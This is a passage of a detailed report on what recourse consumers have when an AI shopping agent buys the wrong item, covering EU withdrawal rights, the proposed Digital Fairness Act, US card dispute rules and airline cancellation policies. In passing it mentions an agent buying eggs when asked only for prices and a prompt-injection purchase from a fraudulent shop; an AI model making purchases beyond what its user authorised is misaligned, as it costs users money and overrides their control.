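More than half of the €13 comes from the agent's choice of express delivery. The user could argue that they never "expressly opted" for it, since they said nothing about speed. But the shop received an order with express selected, and it would be odd to treat the agent's choice of coat as the user's but not its choice of delivery. An agent should probably choose standard delivery unless the user is in a hurry.

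The choice of delivery can determine whether the agent should ask first. Take the earlier rule with a 5% error rate, users who catch 90% of mistakes, a 95% chance of a refund, and a return that takes ten minutes of the user's time, worth €5. Asking is then worth about €1.00 for an order with express delivery and about €0.68 for one with standard delivery. If a question costs the user €0.80, the agent should ask before placing the express order but not the standard one.

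### The withdrawal button

Since 19 June 2026, online shops have also had to offer a withdrawal function, commonly called the withdrawal button, on their websites and apps. It comes from Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which is mainly about financial services. Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update* explains that the directive also added the function to the Consumer Rights Directive for other online contracts. Before this, buyers often had to search for a form or write to customer support.

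De Smedt's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts* says the withdrawal function must be prominent and easy to find. The buyer submits a statement of withdrawal and then confirms it. Buyers can still withdraw by form or email, according to *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*, guidance from the consumer advice center ECC Finland.

Member states had until 19 December 2025 to pass the necessary laws, Mondaq reports. Germany's law took effect on 19 June 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Consumer Law*. Shortly before that date, Belgium's government still hadn't published its draft, according to Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops*. Yet K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026), dated 8 July, describes the button as in effect through national laws in all member states. Belgium may have passed its law by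 then, or the law firm may have generalized. If Belgium had no law yet, its shops might not have had to provide the button, because a directive normally binds private companies only through national law. The 14-day right itself doesn't depend on the button.

An agent that can click "Place order" can presumably click the withdrawal button too, although someone still has to mail the coat back. The buyer doesn't have to explain or negotiate anything, and the agent already has the order details. The law also seems to allow an agent to do this, since any clear statement of the user's decision is enough. When a shop lets buyers withdraw online, it has to send an acknowledgment that they can keep, which gives the user the proof they need.

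But shops designed the button for people. A shop that blocks automated visitors could stop an agent from reaching it, though the agent could send an email instead. Christoph Busch, a law professor, has called for standard software interfaces through which agents could buy, cancel and withdraw, according to *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*. It is also unclear where the button belongs when the user bought through a chat assistant without visiting the shop's site. ECC Finland says buyers must be able to withdraw where they made the contract, which suggests the button should be in the chat.

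The agent should ask before it withdraws, even if it didn't ask before it bought, because withdrawal may be harder to undo than the purchase was. Withdrawal ends the seller's obligations as well as the buyer's. If an agent mistakenly returns a coat the user wanted to keep, the seller doesn't have to supply it again at the sale price, or at all.

The United Kingdom adopted its own version of the 14-day right as an EU member and has kept it, with much the same steps for goods. It left before the EU created the withdrawal button, so British shops don't have to offer one to British customers. They may have to offer one to customers in Ireland, because the directive also covers businesses outside the EU that market to EU consumers, according to Mondaq. An agent working for someone in London should therefore expect to withdraw by email or through the shop's returns page.

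### Whether the right survives when software buys

The EU directive defines a consumer as a natural person acting outside their trade or profession. An AI agent isn't a natural person, so the consumer can only be the user. The same would be true of simpler systems, such as printers that reorder their own ink, an example from Freshfields' summary of the European Commission's 2024 review of consumer law.

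The right probably still applies when an AI agent places the order. The directive doesn't require the consumer to place it personally. The usual reason for the right is that online buyers can't inspect the goods first, which is at least as true of someone who never saw the product page. A seller would have only a weak argument that the directive protects just people who place their own orders, based on its definition of a trader, which expressly includes a business that acts through someone else, while its definition of a consumer has no such wording.

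According to *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the Irish law firm William Fry, the recitals of the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, which explain the purpose of the rules, state that using an agent doesn't waive consumer rights, even if the agent acts with full autonomy. A recital to a proposal isn't legally binding, but it is good evidence of how the Commission understands consumer law.

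The user can still lose the right because of how the agent buys. If a freelancer's agent buys a desk through a business account, the seller may say that the freelancer wasn't acting as a consumer. If the agent buys a cheaper coat from a private individual on a marketplace, there is no right of withdrawal, because the seller isn't a trader. The marketplace has to disclose this before the purchase, but perhaps only the agent will read it.

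That raises the harder question of whether a seller who has informed only the agent has informed the consumer. One plausible answer is that what the agent reads counts as read by the user, so a notice on the checkout page is enough. The other is that the user has to receive the information personally. In that case, a seller who relied on that page has failed to give it, and the user might have a year longer to withdraw.

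In practice, the difference is probably small. The seller must also send a confirmation of the contract in a form the buyer can keep, such as an email, no later than delivery. It must include the withdrawal information unless the buyer already has that in such a form. A user who gets this email will therefore have the information by the time the coat arrives, so the usual 14 days apply on either view. The difference matters if the agent gives the shop an email address that only the agent reads.

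A similar problem arises with the order button. The seller has to make sure the consumer explicitly acknowledges an obligation to pay, and if the seller doesn't, the order doesn't bind the consumer. An agent that orders through a payment interface may never use a button. A mandate the user signed beforehand might count as the acknowledgment, but if it doesn't, the user could refuse to pay without needing to withdraw.

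*Position Paper DFA* (2025), from the Portuguese consumer association DECO, warns that consumers who use chatbots and virtual assistants too often don't know that a contract exists. It asks for explicit consent mechanisms and stronger rules on automated contracts.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission published its proposal for the *Digital Fairness Act* on 11 November 2026. The act would be a regulation, so it would apply in every member state without national laws to implement it. It would replace the existing directive on unfair commercial practices and add rules on matters such as manipulative website design and fairness in contracts.

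The proposed Digital Fairness Act isn't law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to agree on a text. There is no timetable for this, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

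Article 26 of the proposal is about agents that make contracts for consumers. William Fry explains that the first time someone uses such an agent, its provider would have to make them choose between three settings:

- confirming every contract
- confirming only those that meet criteria the user sets, such as a maximum price
- confirming none

The user could change the setting at any time. The Commission would therefore let the user decide whether the agent asks first or buys first, whereas OpenAI and Google have mostly made that choice themselves. A user who picks the middle setting could presumably tell the agent to ask only about goods they can't return, though Jones Day's examples are price and time limits.

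One confirmation would be compulsory, whatever setting the user had chosen. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and get the user's approval. This would apply even if the user could undo the purchase, because the agent might be serving someone else, and a user who doesn't suspect that has no reason to return an item they like.

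The rule could affect Amazon's Auto Buy if Amazon offered it in the EU. The law firm William Fry points out that a retailer has an interest in selling its own products, so a retailer's assistant might never be able to buy from the retailer's own catalog without asking. Auto Buy customers confirm the product and price in advance, but it isn't clear whether that would be enough. CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports that another law firm, Bristows, has asked whether a commission paid only after the sale would count as payment for proposing it.

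William Fry notes that the proposal leaves the validity and effect of contracts to national law, so 27 legal systems would decide who bears the loss when an agent misreads an instruction. For goods, the right of withdrawal mostly avoids this problem, because the user can return the purchase without establishing who was at fault. The proposal also gives agents no general right of access to shops' websites, so Busch's standard interfaces would remain optional. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) treats as an open question whether the proposal protects consumers well where AI agents are involved.

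A companion proposal would amend the Consumer Rights Directive. Subscribers to some audio and video services would lose the right of withdrawal but could instead cancel within a month, according to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026). The change wouldn't affect the coat.

### How reversible this makes ordinary goods

For most goods that an EU consumer buys from a business, the right supports treating the purchase as compensable. The seller can't refuse a withdrawal because of the buyer's reason, and the agent can estimate the cost before ordering. The right is a firmer basis than a shop's own return policy, which the shop can change. The purchase still isn't restorable, because the user loses some money and can't use the rest for several weeks.

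The right of withdrawal particularly strengthens the case for buying first, because the period starts with delivery. A user who ignores every message from the agent will still find a parcel at the door. Using the same invented figures as in the earlier comparison of questions and notices, suppose that 99% of users see the parcel in time, 80% of those recognize the mistake and 95% of withdrawals succeed. Users then undo about 75% of mistakes, compared with 23% for a notice with a 30-minute cancellation window. A question at checkout stops 80% of mistakes before anyone has paid for delivery.

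Sellers bear part of the cost. In the coat example, the shop refunds €5 for a delivery it has already paid for, and it has to inspect and restock the coat. If agents bought freely because returns were easy, shops would probably raise prices or try to block agents.

The right is much less useful for goods that are expensive to send back. Suppose an agent orders a €600 sofa in the wrong color, and returning it costs €80. If withdrawal succeeds 95% of the time, asking first is worth about €4.77 under the earlier rule, without counting the user's time. The seller has to state the return cost in advance when goods can't normally be returned by post, so an agent could check it before deciding whether to ask.

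## What US card rules cover when an agent buys the wrong thing

American buyers have no equivalent to the EU right of withdrawal for ordinary online orders. Apart from special rules for some purchases, such as airline tickets, federal law doesn't require an online shop to take back goods that match the order.

The Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule gives buyers three business days to cancel, but only for certain sales made at the buyer's home or in a temporary location such as a hotel room or fairground. It doesn't cover orders placed entirely online. The commission's rule on mail, internet and telephone orders does cover online shops, but it deals with late shipping. A seller must ship within the time it promised, or within 30 days if it promised nothing. If it can't, the buyer can cancel for a full refund. A user whose agent ordered the wrong thing could therefore use this rule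 only if the seller was late.

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy black headphones. The agent buys white ones for $120 from a page that clearly describes them as white, and the shop delivers them on time. If the shop accepts returns, the user should send them back. If the sale was final, the user can only try disputing the charge with the card issuer, and the rules depend on whether the agent paid by credit card or debit card.

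### When a credit card charge is unauthorized

Regulation Z, the federal regulation on consumer credit, limits what a cardholder can owe for unauthorized use to $50, under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*. The cardholder owes nothing if someone without authority places an online order using only the details printed on the card.

A charge counts as unauthorized only if someone other than the cardholder made it, that person had no actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card, and the cardholder received no benefit from the purchase. Apparent authority generally exists when the cardholder's own conduct gives the seller good reason to believe the buyer has permission.

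The headphones probably fail this test, because the user gave the agent the card to buy headphones. The regulation's official commentary covers a similar situation between people. A cardholder who lets a relative or coworker use the card is liable for purchases that exceed the authority given, until the cardholder tells the issuer that the person may no longer use it. A father who sends his son out for black headphones therefore has to pay for the white ones the son brings home. Telling the issuer afterwards would only protect the father from liability for later purchases.

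The issuer has to prove that the charge was authorized, but that would be easy here. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.13* suggests comparing the purchase with the cardholder's earlier ones and checking where the goods went. The headphones went to the user's home, perhaps from a shop they often use, and the purchase and delivery records would not show that the user wanted black ones.

Fowler had asked his agent only for egg prices, so he would have had a better argument. But he had logged the agent in to an account with a saved card, so Instacart could have said that the agent appeared to have permission. If he ate the eggs, he would also have had trouble denying that he benefited from the purchase.

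### Billing errors

Besides unauthorized use, the billing errors listed in the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* include charges for goods that the consumer didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver "as agreed". The commentary's examples include goods "different from that agreed upon", late delivery, the wrong quantity and delivery to the wrong address.

The shop delivered correctly because it sent the white headphones the agent had agreed to buy. If the agent had ordered black ones and the shop had sent white, the user would have a clear billing error.

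The procedure favors consumers. The issuer must receive a written notice within 60 days of sending the first statement that shows the charge. If the agent buys the headphones on 3 March and the issuer sends statements on the 20th of each month, the notice must arrive by 19 May, 11 weeks after the purchase. The issuer then has the rest of that billing cycle and two more full cycles to decide, up to 90 days. If the notice arrives on 19 May, the issuer has until about 20 July.

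Until the issuer decides, the user doesn't have to pay the $120, and the issuer can't report it as overdue. The regulation doesn't require buyers to try to resolve this kind of dispute with the seller first, though the CFPB advises it. An issuer that misses the deadline generally has to credit the amount even if there was no error.

### Refusing the parcel

The user might instead refuse the parcel at the door and claim that they never accepted the headphones. But in the commentary's example of a valid refusal, the consumer rejected the goods because they "did not comply with the contract". Here the contract was for white headphones and white headphones arrived, so on this reading refusing them would not help the user.

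*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, published by the law firm Goodwin in June 2026, suggests that consumers can back out of an agent's purchase more easily under the non-acceptance rule than under the rules on authority.

The regulation's wording gives this reading some support. It covers goods "not accepted by the consumer" without requiring a good reason for refusing them, and the commentary mentions refusing non-complying goods only as an example. State law determines whether the consumer accepted the goods. Under the sales law that nearly every state has adopted, a buyer who rejects goods that match the order has arguably not accepted them, even though the rejection breaks the contract. The user could then win the dispute with the card issuer and still owe the shop damages. A shop probably wouldn't sue over $120, but it might close the user's account.

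The narrower reading still seems better. If every refusal counted, anyone with a credit card could cancel almost any online order for free until the parcel arrived, and the commentary's mention of the contract would serve no purpose. Goodwin warns sellers about "buyer's remorse dressed up as a Regulation Z dispute", so it may be predicting what consumers will try more than describing their rights. The regulation requires the issuer to credit the account only if it finds an error or doesn't follow the procedure, whereas Goodwin says the issuer must do so after a reasonable investigation.

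In any case, the user has to act quickly, because someone who opens the box and wears the white headphones for a month has almost certainly accepted them.

### Claims against the seller

Regulation Z also lets a cardholder raise a complaint about the seller with the card issuer and withhold payment. Several conditions apply:

- The cardholder has tried in good faith to settle the matter with the seller.
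- The purchase cost more than $50.
- It took place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address.
- The cardholder still owes the money.

The price and distance conditions don't apply to some sellers with close ties to the issuer, such as a shop that issues its own card. For other online orders, whether the purchase took place at the buyer's home or the seller's office depends on state law.

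A user who has paid part of the bill may still meet the last condition, because the issuer has to apply payments to other purchases first. If the user owes $300, including $120 for the headphones, and pays $200, the first $180 goes to the other purchases and $20 goes to the headphones. The user can still dispute the remaining $100. A billing error claim has no such condition, so a user who has already paid the whole bill can still make one.

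In the headphones example, the user has no complaint against the shop. The regulation lets cardholders use any claims they have against the seller under state law, but it doesn't create new ones. It would help this user only if state law let them cancel the contract because of the agent's mistake, as some lawyers argue it might.

### Debit cards

Debit cards and other electronic transfers from a bank account come under Regulation E, which protects buyers less. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains that the limit on a consumer's liability for a lost or stolen card depends on how quickly they report it. A consumer who tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss owes at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500. If the consumer doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the bank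 sending the statement that shows it, there is no limit on their liability for later transfers that a report would have prevented.

Regulation E has no equivalent of the billing error for goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed. The Regulation E errors listed in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z* concern the transfer itself, such as an unauthorized payment or one missing from the statement. The list includes an "incorrect" transfer, but the bank transferred exactly the $120 the shop charged. Even if the shop had sent the wrong color, a debit card user would have to rely on the shop or the card network.

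Regulation E also excludes transfers by someone the consumer gave an access device, meaning a card, code or other way into the account. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, if that person exceeds the authority given, the consumer is "fully liable" until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. If the agent misread the request and bought ten pairs of headphones, a user who had given it a debit card could owe the full $1,200.

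The two regulations may also differ in how they treat a purchase from a fraudulent shop that an agent makes because of a prompt injection. The debit card commentary treats a transfer as unauthorized if the thief obtained the card or code from the consumer through fraud. The credit card commentary also covers a thief who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, which fits this case much better. A credit card is usually the safer choice for a user who lets an agent shop.

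### Whether software is a "person"

The debit card exception applies only when the consumer gave the access device to a "person". The definition of that word, which the legal collection Lexaris reproduces, covers natural persons and organizations such as corporations and partnerships. Software is neither, so a consumer who gave a card to an agent could argue that the exception doesn't apply and that the bank has to refund the unwanted purchase.

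Lawyers disagree about how open this question is. Goodwin considers it "largely settled" between users and banks: someone who gives their credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible for what follows unless they have told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for retail banks, is less sure. In *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a January paper based on a two-day symposium, it asks whether a consumer who lets an agent into their account has provided an access device. For credit cards, it says it is "at best, unclear" whether letting an agent shop gives the agent authority to use the card. The association's members would mostly benefit from Goodwin's answer, so its doubts deserve some weight.

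But the consumer's argument has a problem, because a transfer is unauthorized only if a "person other than the consumer" initiated it. If software isn't a person, then either the consumer or the company running the agent must have made the purchase. If the consumer made it, using the agent as a tool, the transfer wasn't unauthorized and the consumer pays. If the company made it, then a person other than the consumer did initiate the transfer, since an organization counts as a person, but the consumer still pays because they gave the company the card.

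The consumer's best argument may be that the company made the purchase but never received the card. Fowler, for instance, gave Operator only a logged-in browser. A bank could reply that a login is a way into the account if it can be used to spend money. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that giving an agent credentials, or the keys that programs use to connect to an account, may count as furnishing an access device.

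For credit cards, state law determines who has authority, and that law also developed around people. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), a law journal article, describes agency as a consensual relationship in which one person acts for another. Software can't consent, but a court could still hold the user to the purchase by treating the agent as a tool and the order as the user's own. As of October 2025, courts had not yet applied these principles to autonomous AI, according to *The Next AI Frontier*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

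Goodwin's conclusion therefore seems likely to be right for the headphones, though no court has confirmed it. The argument about the word "person" is more useful when the user never gave the agent permission to buy.

### What the card networks add

Visa, Mastercard and the other networks have their own dispute rules, which protect cardholders beyond what the law requires. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, these rules cover problems including fraud, processing errors, undelivered goods, counterfeits and cancelled transactions. The networks also promise that cardholders will owe nothing for unauthorized transactions, subject to conditions. The dispute rules matter most to debit card users, since Regulation E gives them little help with disputes about goods.

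The promise of zero liability doesn't help with the white headphones, because it also covers only unauthorized purchases. The networks let buyers dispute goods that don't match the seller's description, but the shop correctly described these as white.

A dispute over cancelled or returned goods is more promising. It mainly covers sellers who withhold a refund they owe or who didn't properly disclose that they wouldn't accept returns. If the only notice of a final sale was on a page the agent read, the user could argue that the shop never told them. Goodwin advises shops to prevent this by making sure the user sees the refund and return policies before the agent completes the purchase.

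When a cardholder wins a dispute, the seller usually bears the loss. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the issuer refunds the cardholder and then recovers the money from the seller through a chargeback, unless the seller has enough evidence that the buyer authorized the payment. Sellers with too many chargebacks also risk penalties or losing their card processing. A seller that expected many disputes over agents' purchases would have good reason to block agents.

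The networks' changes for agents deal mostly with this evidence. Goodwin reports that Visa now requires companies that let agents place orders to register with the network, verify the user's instructions, enforce the user's limits and keep records. Visa has also developed credentials that identify an agent to the companies processing the payment. Mastercard links each agent to a consumer's account and a record of what that consumer authorized.

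These measures could stop an agent from spending $300 when the user's limit is $150. Neither law firm describes a new dispute category for an agent that buys the wrong color within its limits. American Express's planned guarantee would cover that mistake, but it is a separate promise to its customers.

| Route | What the user would have to establish | Likely result for the white headphones |
|---|---|---|
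| Credit card, unauthorized use | The agent had no authority to use the card | Fails |
| Credit card, goods not delivered as agreed | The shop sent something the agent didn't order | Fails |
| Credit card, goods not accepted | Refusing matching goods is enough | Doubtful |
| Credit card, claim against the seller | State law entitles the user to a refund from the shop | Fails, unless the user can cancel the contract for mistake |
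| Debit card, unauthorized transfer | Someone without authority made the purchase, and the user hadn't given them access | Probably fails |
| Card network dispute | The shop misdescribed the headphones or withheld a refund it owed | Fails if the shop made its terms clear |

A card dispute therefore adds very little to the user's chance of a refund after an agent's ordinary mistake. The user doesn't need a dispute if the shop accepts returns, and will probably lose one if it doesn't. When deciding whether to ask before a final sale, an agent should assume that the user won't be able to get the money back through a dispute.

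### How approving a purchase affects a dispute

Asking the user to confirm a purchase can prevent a mistake, but it also gives the shop evidence to use against a chargeback. If the agent shows the user "white headphones, $120, final sale" and the user approves, the user can hardly claim afterwards that the agent had no authority to buy them.

Approving a wrong order hurts the user more if they would otherwise have had a strong claim. Suppose the shop gives no refunds on the $120 white headphones, and a user who never approved them has a 10% chance of winning a dispute. A recorded approval lowers that to 2%. If the agent buys without asking, each wrong order costs the user an average of $108. If it asks first, a user who catches 90% of mistakes loses an average of about $12 per mistake. Asking would leave the user worse off only if they caught fewer than about 8% of mistakes.

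Someone like Fowler gives up more by approving a purchase, because his claim would have been stronger. If he had a 50% chance of winning a dispute without an approval, asking first would have to prevent about half of such mistakes to be worthwhile. That seems realistic, since someone who only wanted prices would probably notice a request to pay.

Goodwin tells companies that a checkbox or voice prompt isn't enough of a record, and that they should be able to show what the user reviewed, when and under what conditions. If the agent asked only "Place this order for $120?", the approval would prove that the user agreed to the price, but not whether they agreed to the color.

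A record of what the user approved can also help the user. If they approved black headphones and the agent ordered another color, the record would support a claim against the company that provides the agent, but not against the shop, which sold what the agent ordered.

### A chance to correct the error

A confirmation could also remove a right to cancel that some buyers may have under state law. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law on electronic contracts, has been in force for years in nearly the whole country. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* counts 49 states and the District of Columbia, with New York the exception. The act allows automated systems to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did, so the user can't get out of buying the headphones just because they never saw the order.

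Section 10 of the act lets individuals undo some mistakes. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 10*, which has the usual wording, covers an error that an individual makes "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" if that electronic agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. An electronic agent can be any automated system, including an ordinary online checkout.

For example, a shopper types 100 mugs instead of 10 on a website that takes the order without a review page. The shopper can cancel the order by promptly telling the seller about the mistake and returning the mugs unused, following any reasonable return instructions. The shopper would not have this right if the site had shown a page where they could correct the quantity.

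The section therefore addresses the shopper's own error in dealing with the seller's software. In the headphones case, the user asked for the black headphones they wanted, and their software made the error.

Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, apply the section to shopping agents anyway. They argue that when an agent buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, for example, the customer can reverse the purchase if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* also connects the act's rules on errors with mistakes by consumers' own agents.

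This reading has some basis in the text, because the company that provides the agent could be the "other person". A user who typed 100 into a shopping agent when they meant 10 would then have made an error in dealing with that company's software. But the argument is much weaker when the agent misreads a correct instruction, since the user made no error. It is also unclear why a shop should lose the sale because another company's agent had no review page.

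The wording varies slightly between states. The Maine Legislature's *§9410. Effect of change or error* refers to the electronic agent "of a person" instead of "another person", which makes it easier to include the buyer's own software. But it still requires an error by the individual, so it probably wouldn't help with the headphones.

If section 10 does apply, sellers and agent companies can't remove the right in their terms and conditions. The District of Columbia's version, published by Justia as *Section 28-4909*, bars the parties from changing this rule by agreement. But the right doesn't apply if they give the user a chance to correct the order. Stern and Greenwood recommend a review step for this reason, and say that a customer who could have corrected a mistake and didn't has arguably accepted the purchase.

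An agent that buys before asking might satisfy the same rule by offering a cancel button. The section refers to preventing or correcting an error, and a user who is notified and has 24 hours to cancel can correct one. A 30-minute window at 2 am gives the user much less opportunity to do so. Stern and Greenwood ask how long a reasonable period would be, but neither they nor the section gives a number.

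Where section 10 doesn't apply, the user can fall back on the ordinary law of mistake, which is narrow. As Stern and Greenwood explain, one side can sometimes escape a contract because of a serious mistake whose risk it didn't bear. The other side must also have had reason to know about the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be grossly unfair. A shop has no reason to suspect a mistake when an agent orders one pair of white headphones, but it might if the agent ordered 100 pairs for delivery to an apartment.

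### What regulators, courts and Congress have said

In a January 2026 paper, the Consumer Bankers Association reported that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on payments made by agents. It expected no immediate change in the law and thought the law might not need to change. Instead, it suggested private rules, modeled on those of the card networks, for everyone involved, including agent developers. The association represents banks, which would gain if developers accepted more responsibility, but the proposal is sensible because the networks already settle many disputes that the law doesn't cover.

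The paper also warns that agents may start to pay in other ways, including with cryptocurrency. These payments could be cheaper, but they might not have the same dispute rights. An agent that saved the user $2 by avoiding the card could leave them without a remedy if the shop sent nothing. The agent should probably have to ask before changing the payment method, even if it doesn't have to ask before buying.

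The law doesn't seem to have become much clearer since. In June, Goodwin wrote that the legal framework still didn't specifically address agents' payments. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act has not become law. FBT Gibbons' *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* discusses a court ruling involving Perplexity, an AI company whose shopping agent Amazon has tried to keep off its site, but that dispute is about whether an agent may enter a shop's website. The law firm still lists who pays for a wrong product as an open question.

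Goodwin expects the harder disputes to be between users and the companies that provide their agents. Its example is a flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and make a connection. The user could argue that they had approved only a usable ticket. Goodwin thinks courts would have to decide such cases individually, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

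For most shopping mistakes, a claim against the agent's provider costs too much to be worthwhile. The symposium's participants doubted that many consumers would bring small claims against these providers, partly because the providers' terms often require private arbitration and rule out class actions. A user who lost $120 could easily spend more than that proving which color they had asked for.

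## Purchases for which recourse fails

An agent that books the wrong flight can cost its user the whole fare. A card dispute is unlikely to recover it, because the airline sold the ticket the agent ordered, and the EU right of withdrawal doesn't cover flights. Similar gaps exist for hotel rooms, concert tickets, downloads and engraved rings. Some relief usually remains, but it may last only a day or end when the user opens the box.

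### Airline fares

Only four provisions of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive apply to passenger transport, according to its consolidated text (EUR-Lex, 2022). One of them requires the buyer's express consent to any extra charge. A user can therefore claim back €30 for travel insurance that an airline's website preselected and the agent overlooked, but the directive gives them no right to recover a €400 fare if the agent books the wrong day.

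The European Commission lists two directives that have since changed this text. One introduced the withdrawal button, and EU Monitor reproduces part of it. The other is on sustainable consumption and applies from September 2026. Neither appears to change the exclusions from the right of withdrawal.

Air travelers in the United States have a little more protection. If a customer books at least a week before departure, the airline must either let them cancel within 24 hours for a full refund or let them hold the fare for 24 hours without paying. Travelers United's *Air Fares, Schedules, and Tickets* says people called this the "fat-finger rule" when regulators first debated it, because most customers book by computer. An agent that selects the wrong date makes a similar mistake.

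The US Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket* says airlines don't have to offer both a hold and free cancellation. If an airline offers only the hold, an agent that pays immediately has no federal right to cancel for free. Airlines also don't have to change a date or correct a misspelled name for free, so it may be cheaper to cancel the ticket and book again. But Southwest Airlines' *Customer Service Plan* promises free cancellation only for an "unchanged" reservation, so an agent that tries to fix the date first could lose the refund.

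For an agent, a hold is better than a refund. The main drawback of asking before buying a flight is that the fare may rise or the seat may sell out while the user is busy. With a hold, the agent can secure the price, ask the user, and pay if they approve. The user risks nothing by taking up to a day to reply.

The rule doesn't cover last-minute bookings, though some airlines go further than it requires. Daily Passport, a travel site, reports that American Airlines gives a full refund on tickets booked at least two days before departure, and Alaska Airlines on those booked at least one day before. It also says many European airlines offer 24 hours to cancel as a courtesy.

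The 24-hour rule was still in force on 9 July 2026, according to eCFR's *Customer Service Plan*, the government's online copy of the regulation. The section containing the rule was not amended in 2025, and an amendment on 2 July 2026 left the 24-hour paragraph in place. The US Department of Transportation probably made that amendment as part of restoring its older requirements on baggage and other fees, after an appeals court struck down stricter ones from 2024.

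The change in fee rules could also cause mistakes. Airlines must still disclose these fees but no longer have to show them alongside the fare, according to Travel News' *US drops airline fee transparency rule*. An agent that compares only fares might choose a ticket that costs more once the user adds a bag. Crowell & Moring's *A Busy Week for Aviation Regulatory Developments* (2026) reports that the department has also proposed letting sellers display parts of a fare as prominently as the total, and is considering repealing its full-fare advertising rule.

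### Who sold the ticket

The 24-hour rule applies to airlines but not to online travel agencies. Mark Pestronk, a legal columnist for the trade publication Travel Weekly, writes that it covers carriers with at least one aircraft of 30 or more seats, including foreign carriers that fly to or from the United States. An airline could require agencies to follow the refund part of the rule, but Pestronk knows of none that has.

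Under the rules of ARC, which handles ticket payments between travel agencies and airlines, an agency can void a ticket until 11:59 pm on the next business day. For a ticket issued on a Friday, that means Monday night. But the agency doesn't have to void a ticket when a customer asks, and Pestronk says many online agencies have no-refund rules.

Expedia and Priceline typically allow 24 hours to cancel a booking, while smaller agencies that travelers find through comparison sites generally don't, according to Thrifty Traveler. An AI agent that searches for the lowest price is likely to book with one of the smaller agencies.

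A small agency's lower fare may not make up for the added cost of mistakes. In the earlier comparison of questions and notices, users undid 68% of mistakes when they had 24 hours to cancel. At that rate, if 5% of bookings are wrong and undoing one costs $10, mistakes on $400 fares cost an average of about $7 per booking. At an agency where recourse succeeds only 10% of the time, they cost about $18. If the agent doesn't ask first, the small agency would have to be at least $11 cheaper to be worth using.

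It can be hard to tell whether an AI agent has bought a ticket from the airline or from an agency. If the agent fills in the form on the airline's website, the user has presumably bought from the airline. If the user books inside a chat window and a travel company processes the order, they have probably bought from an agency, even if they saw only the airline's name. The name on the card statement can help identify the seller, but it appears only after the booking, so a careful agent would find out who the seller is before paying.

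Amazon's Buy for Me lets customers order from other retailers in the Amazon app, with Amazon's AI handling the payment. AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?* notes that Amazon's return policies don't apply to these orders. A customer who is used to Amazon's returns could easily approve such a purchase without realizing that the terms are different.

### A $400 ticket for the wrong date

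A writer for AARP tested Operator in 2025 with a request that could easily have produced a wrong date. The agent had to look up the academic calendars of the writer's college-age children and find direct flights for a family vacation that didn't conflict with them. When it was ready to book, Operator stopped to ask for permission and payment details, and the writer ended the test.

If Operator had used the previous year's calendar, its question would have shown dates that looked reasonable. The writer could have caught the mistake only by knowing the term dates or looking them up. A better question would have shown the calendar Operator relied on, along with the flights.

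Suppose an agent without such a gate buys a nonrefundable ticket for $400 at 10 am on Monday 1 February 2027. The user wanted to fly on 12 March, but the agent booked 19 March. This table shows how much the user is entitled to get back.

| Where the agent bought the ticket | Noticed after 2 hours (noon on Monday) | Noticed after 30 hours (4 pm on Tuesday) | Noticed after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
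| Airline that allows exactly 24 hours | $400 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Delta, which allows until midnight on the following day | $400 | $400 | Nothing |
| Airline that offers only a free hold | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Large online agency with a 24-hour policy | $400 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Small agency with a no-refund policy | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Two hours after buying a ticket directly from most airlines, a user can still cancel for a full refund. If they paid by credit card, the airline has seven business days to refund them, which here means until 10 February. The user still has to buy the right ticket. If it now costs $460, the mistake has cost them $60, and they have $860 tied up until the refund arrives. So the agent should check the price of the correct flight before it cancels the wrong one.

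After 30 hours, whether the purchase can be undone depends on small differences in the terms. Thrifty Traveler reports that Delta's deadline is midnight at the end of the day after booking, which helps this user because the agent booked in the morning. If it had booked at 11 pm, the window would have closed after 25 hours. The small agency could also still void the ticket on Tuesday afternoon, so it is worth asking, though the agency can refuse.

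After a week, the user can pay to change the date if the fare allows it. The airline owes them a refund only if it cancels or significantly changes the flight and they turn down the alternatives. According to the US Department of Transportation (2024), a significant change includes a departure or arrival that moves by more than three hours on a domestic flight or six on an international one, a different airport, an extra connection or a lower class of service. A travel agency owes the same refund if its name appears on the card statement.

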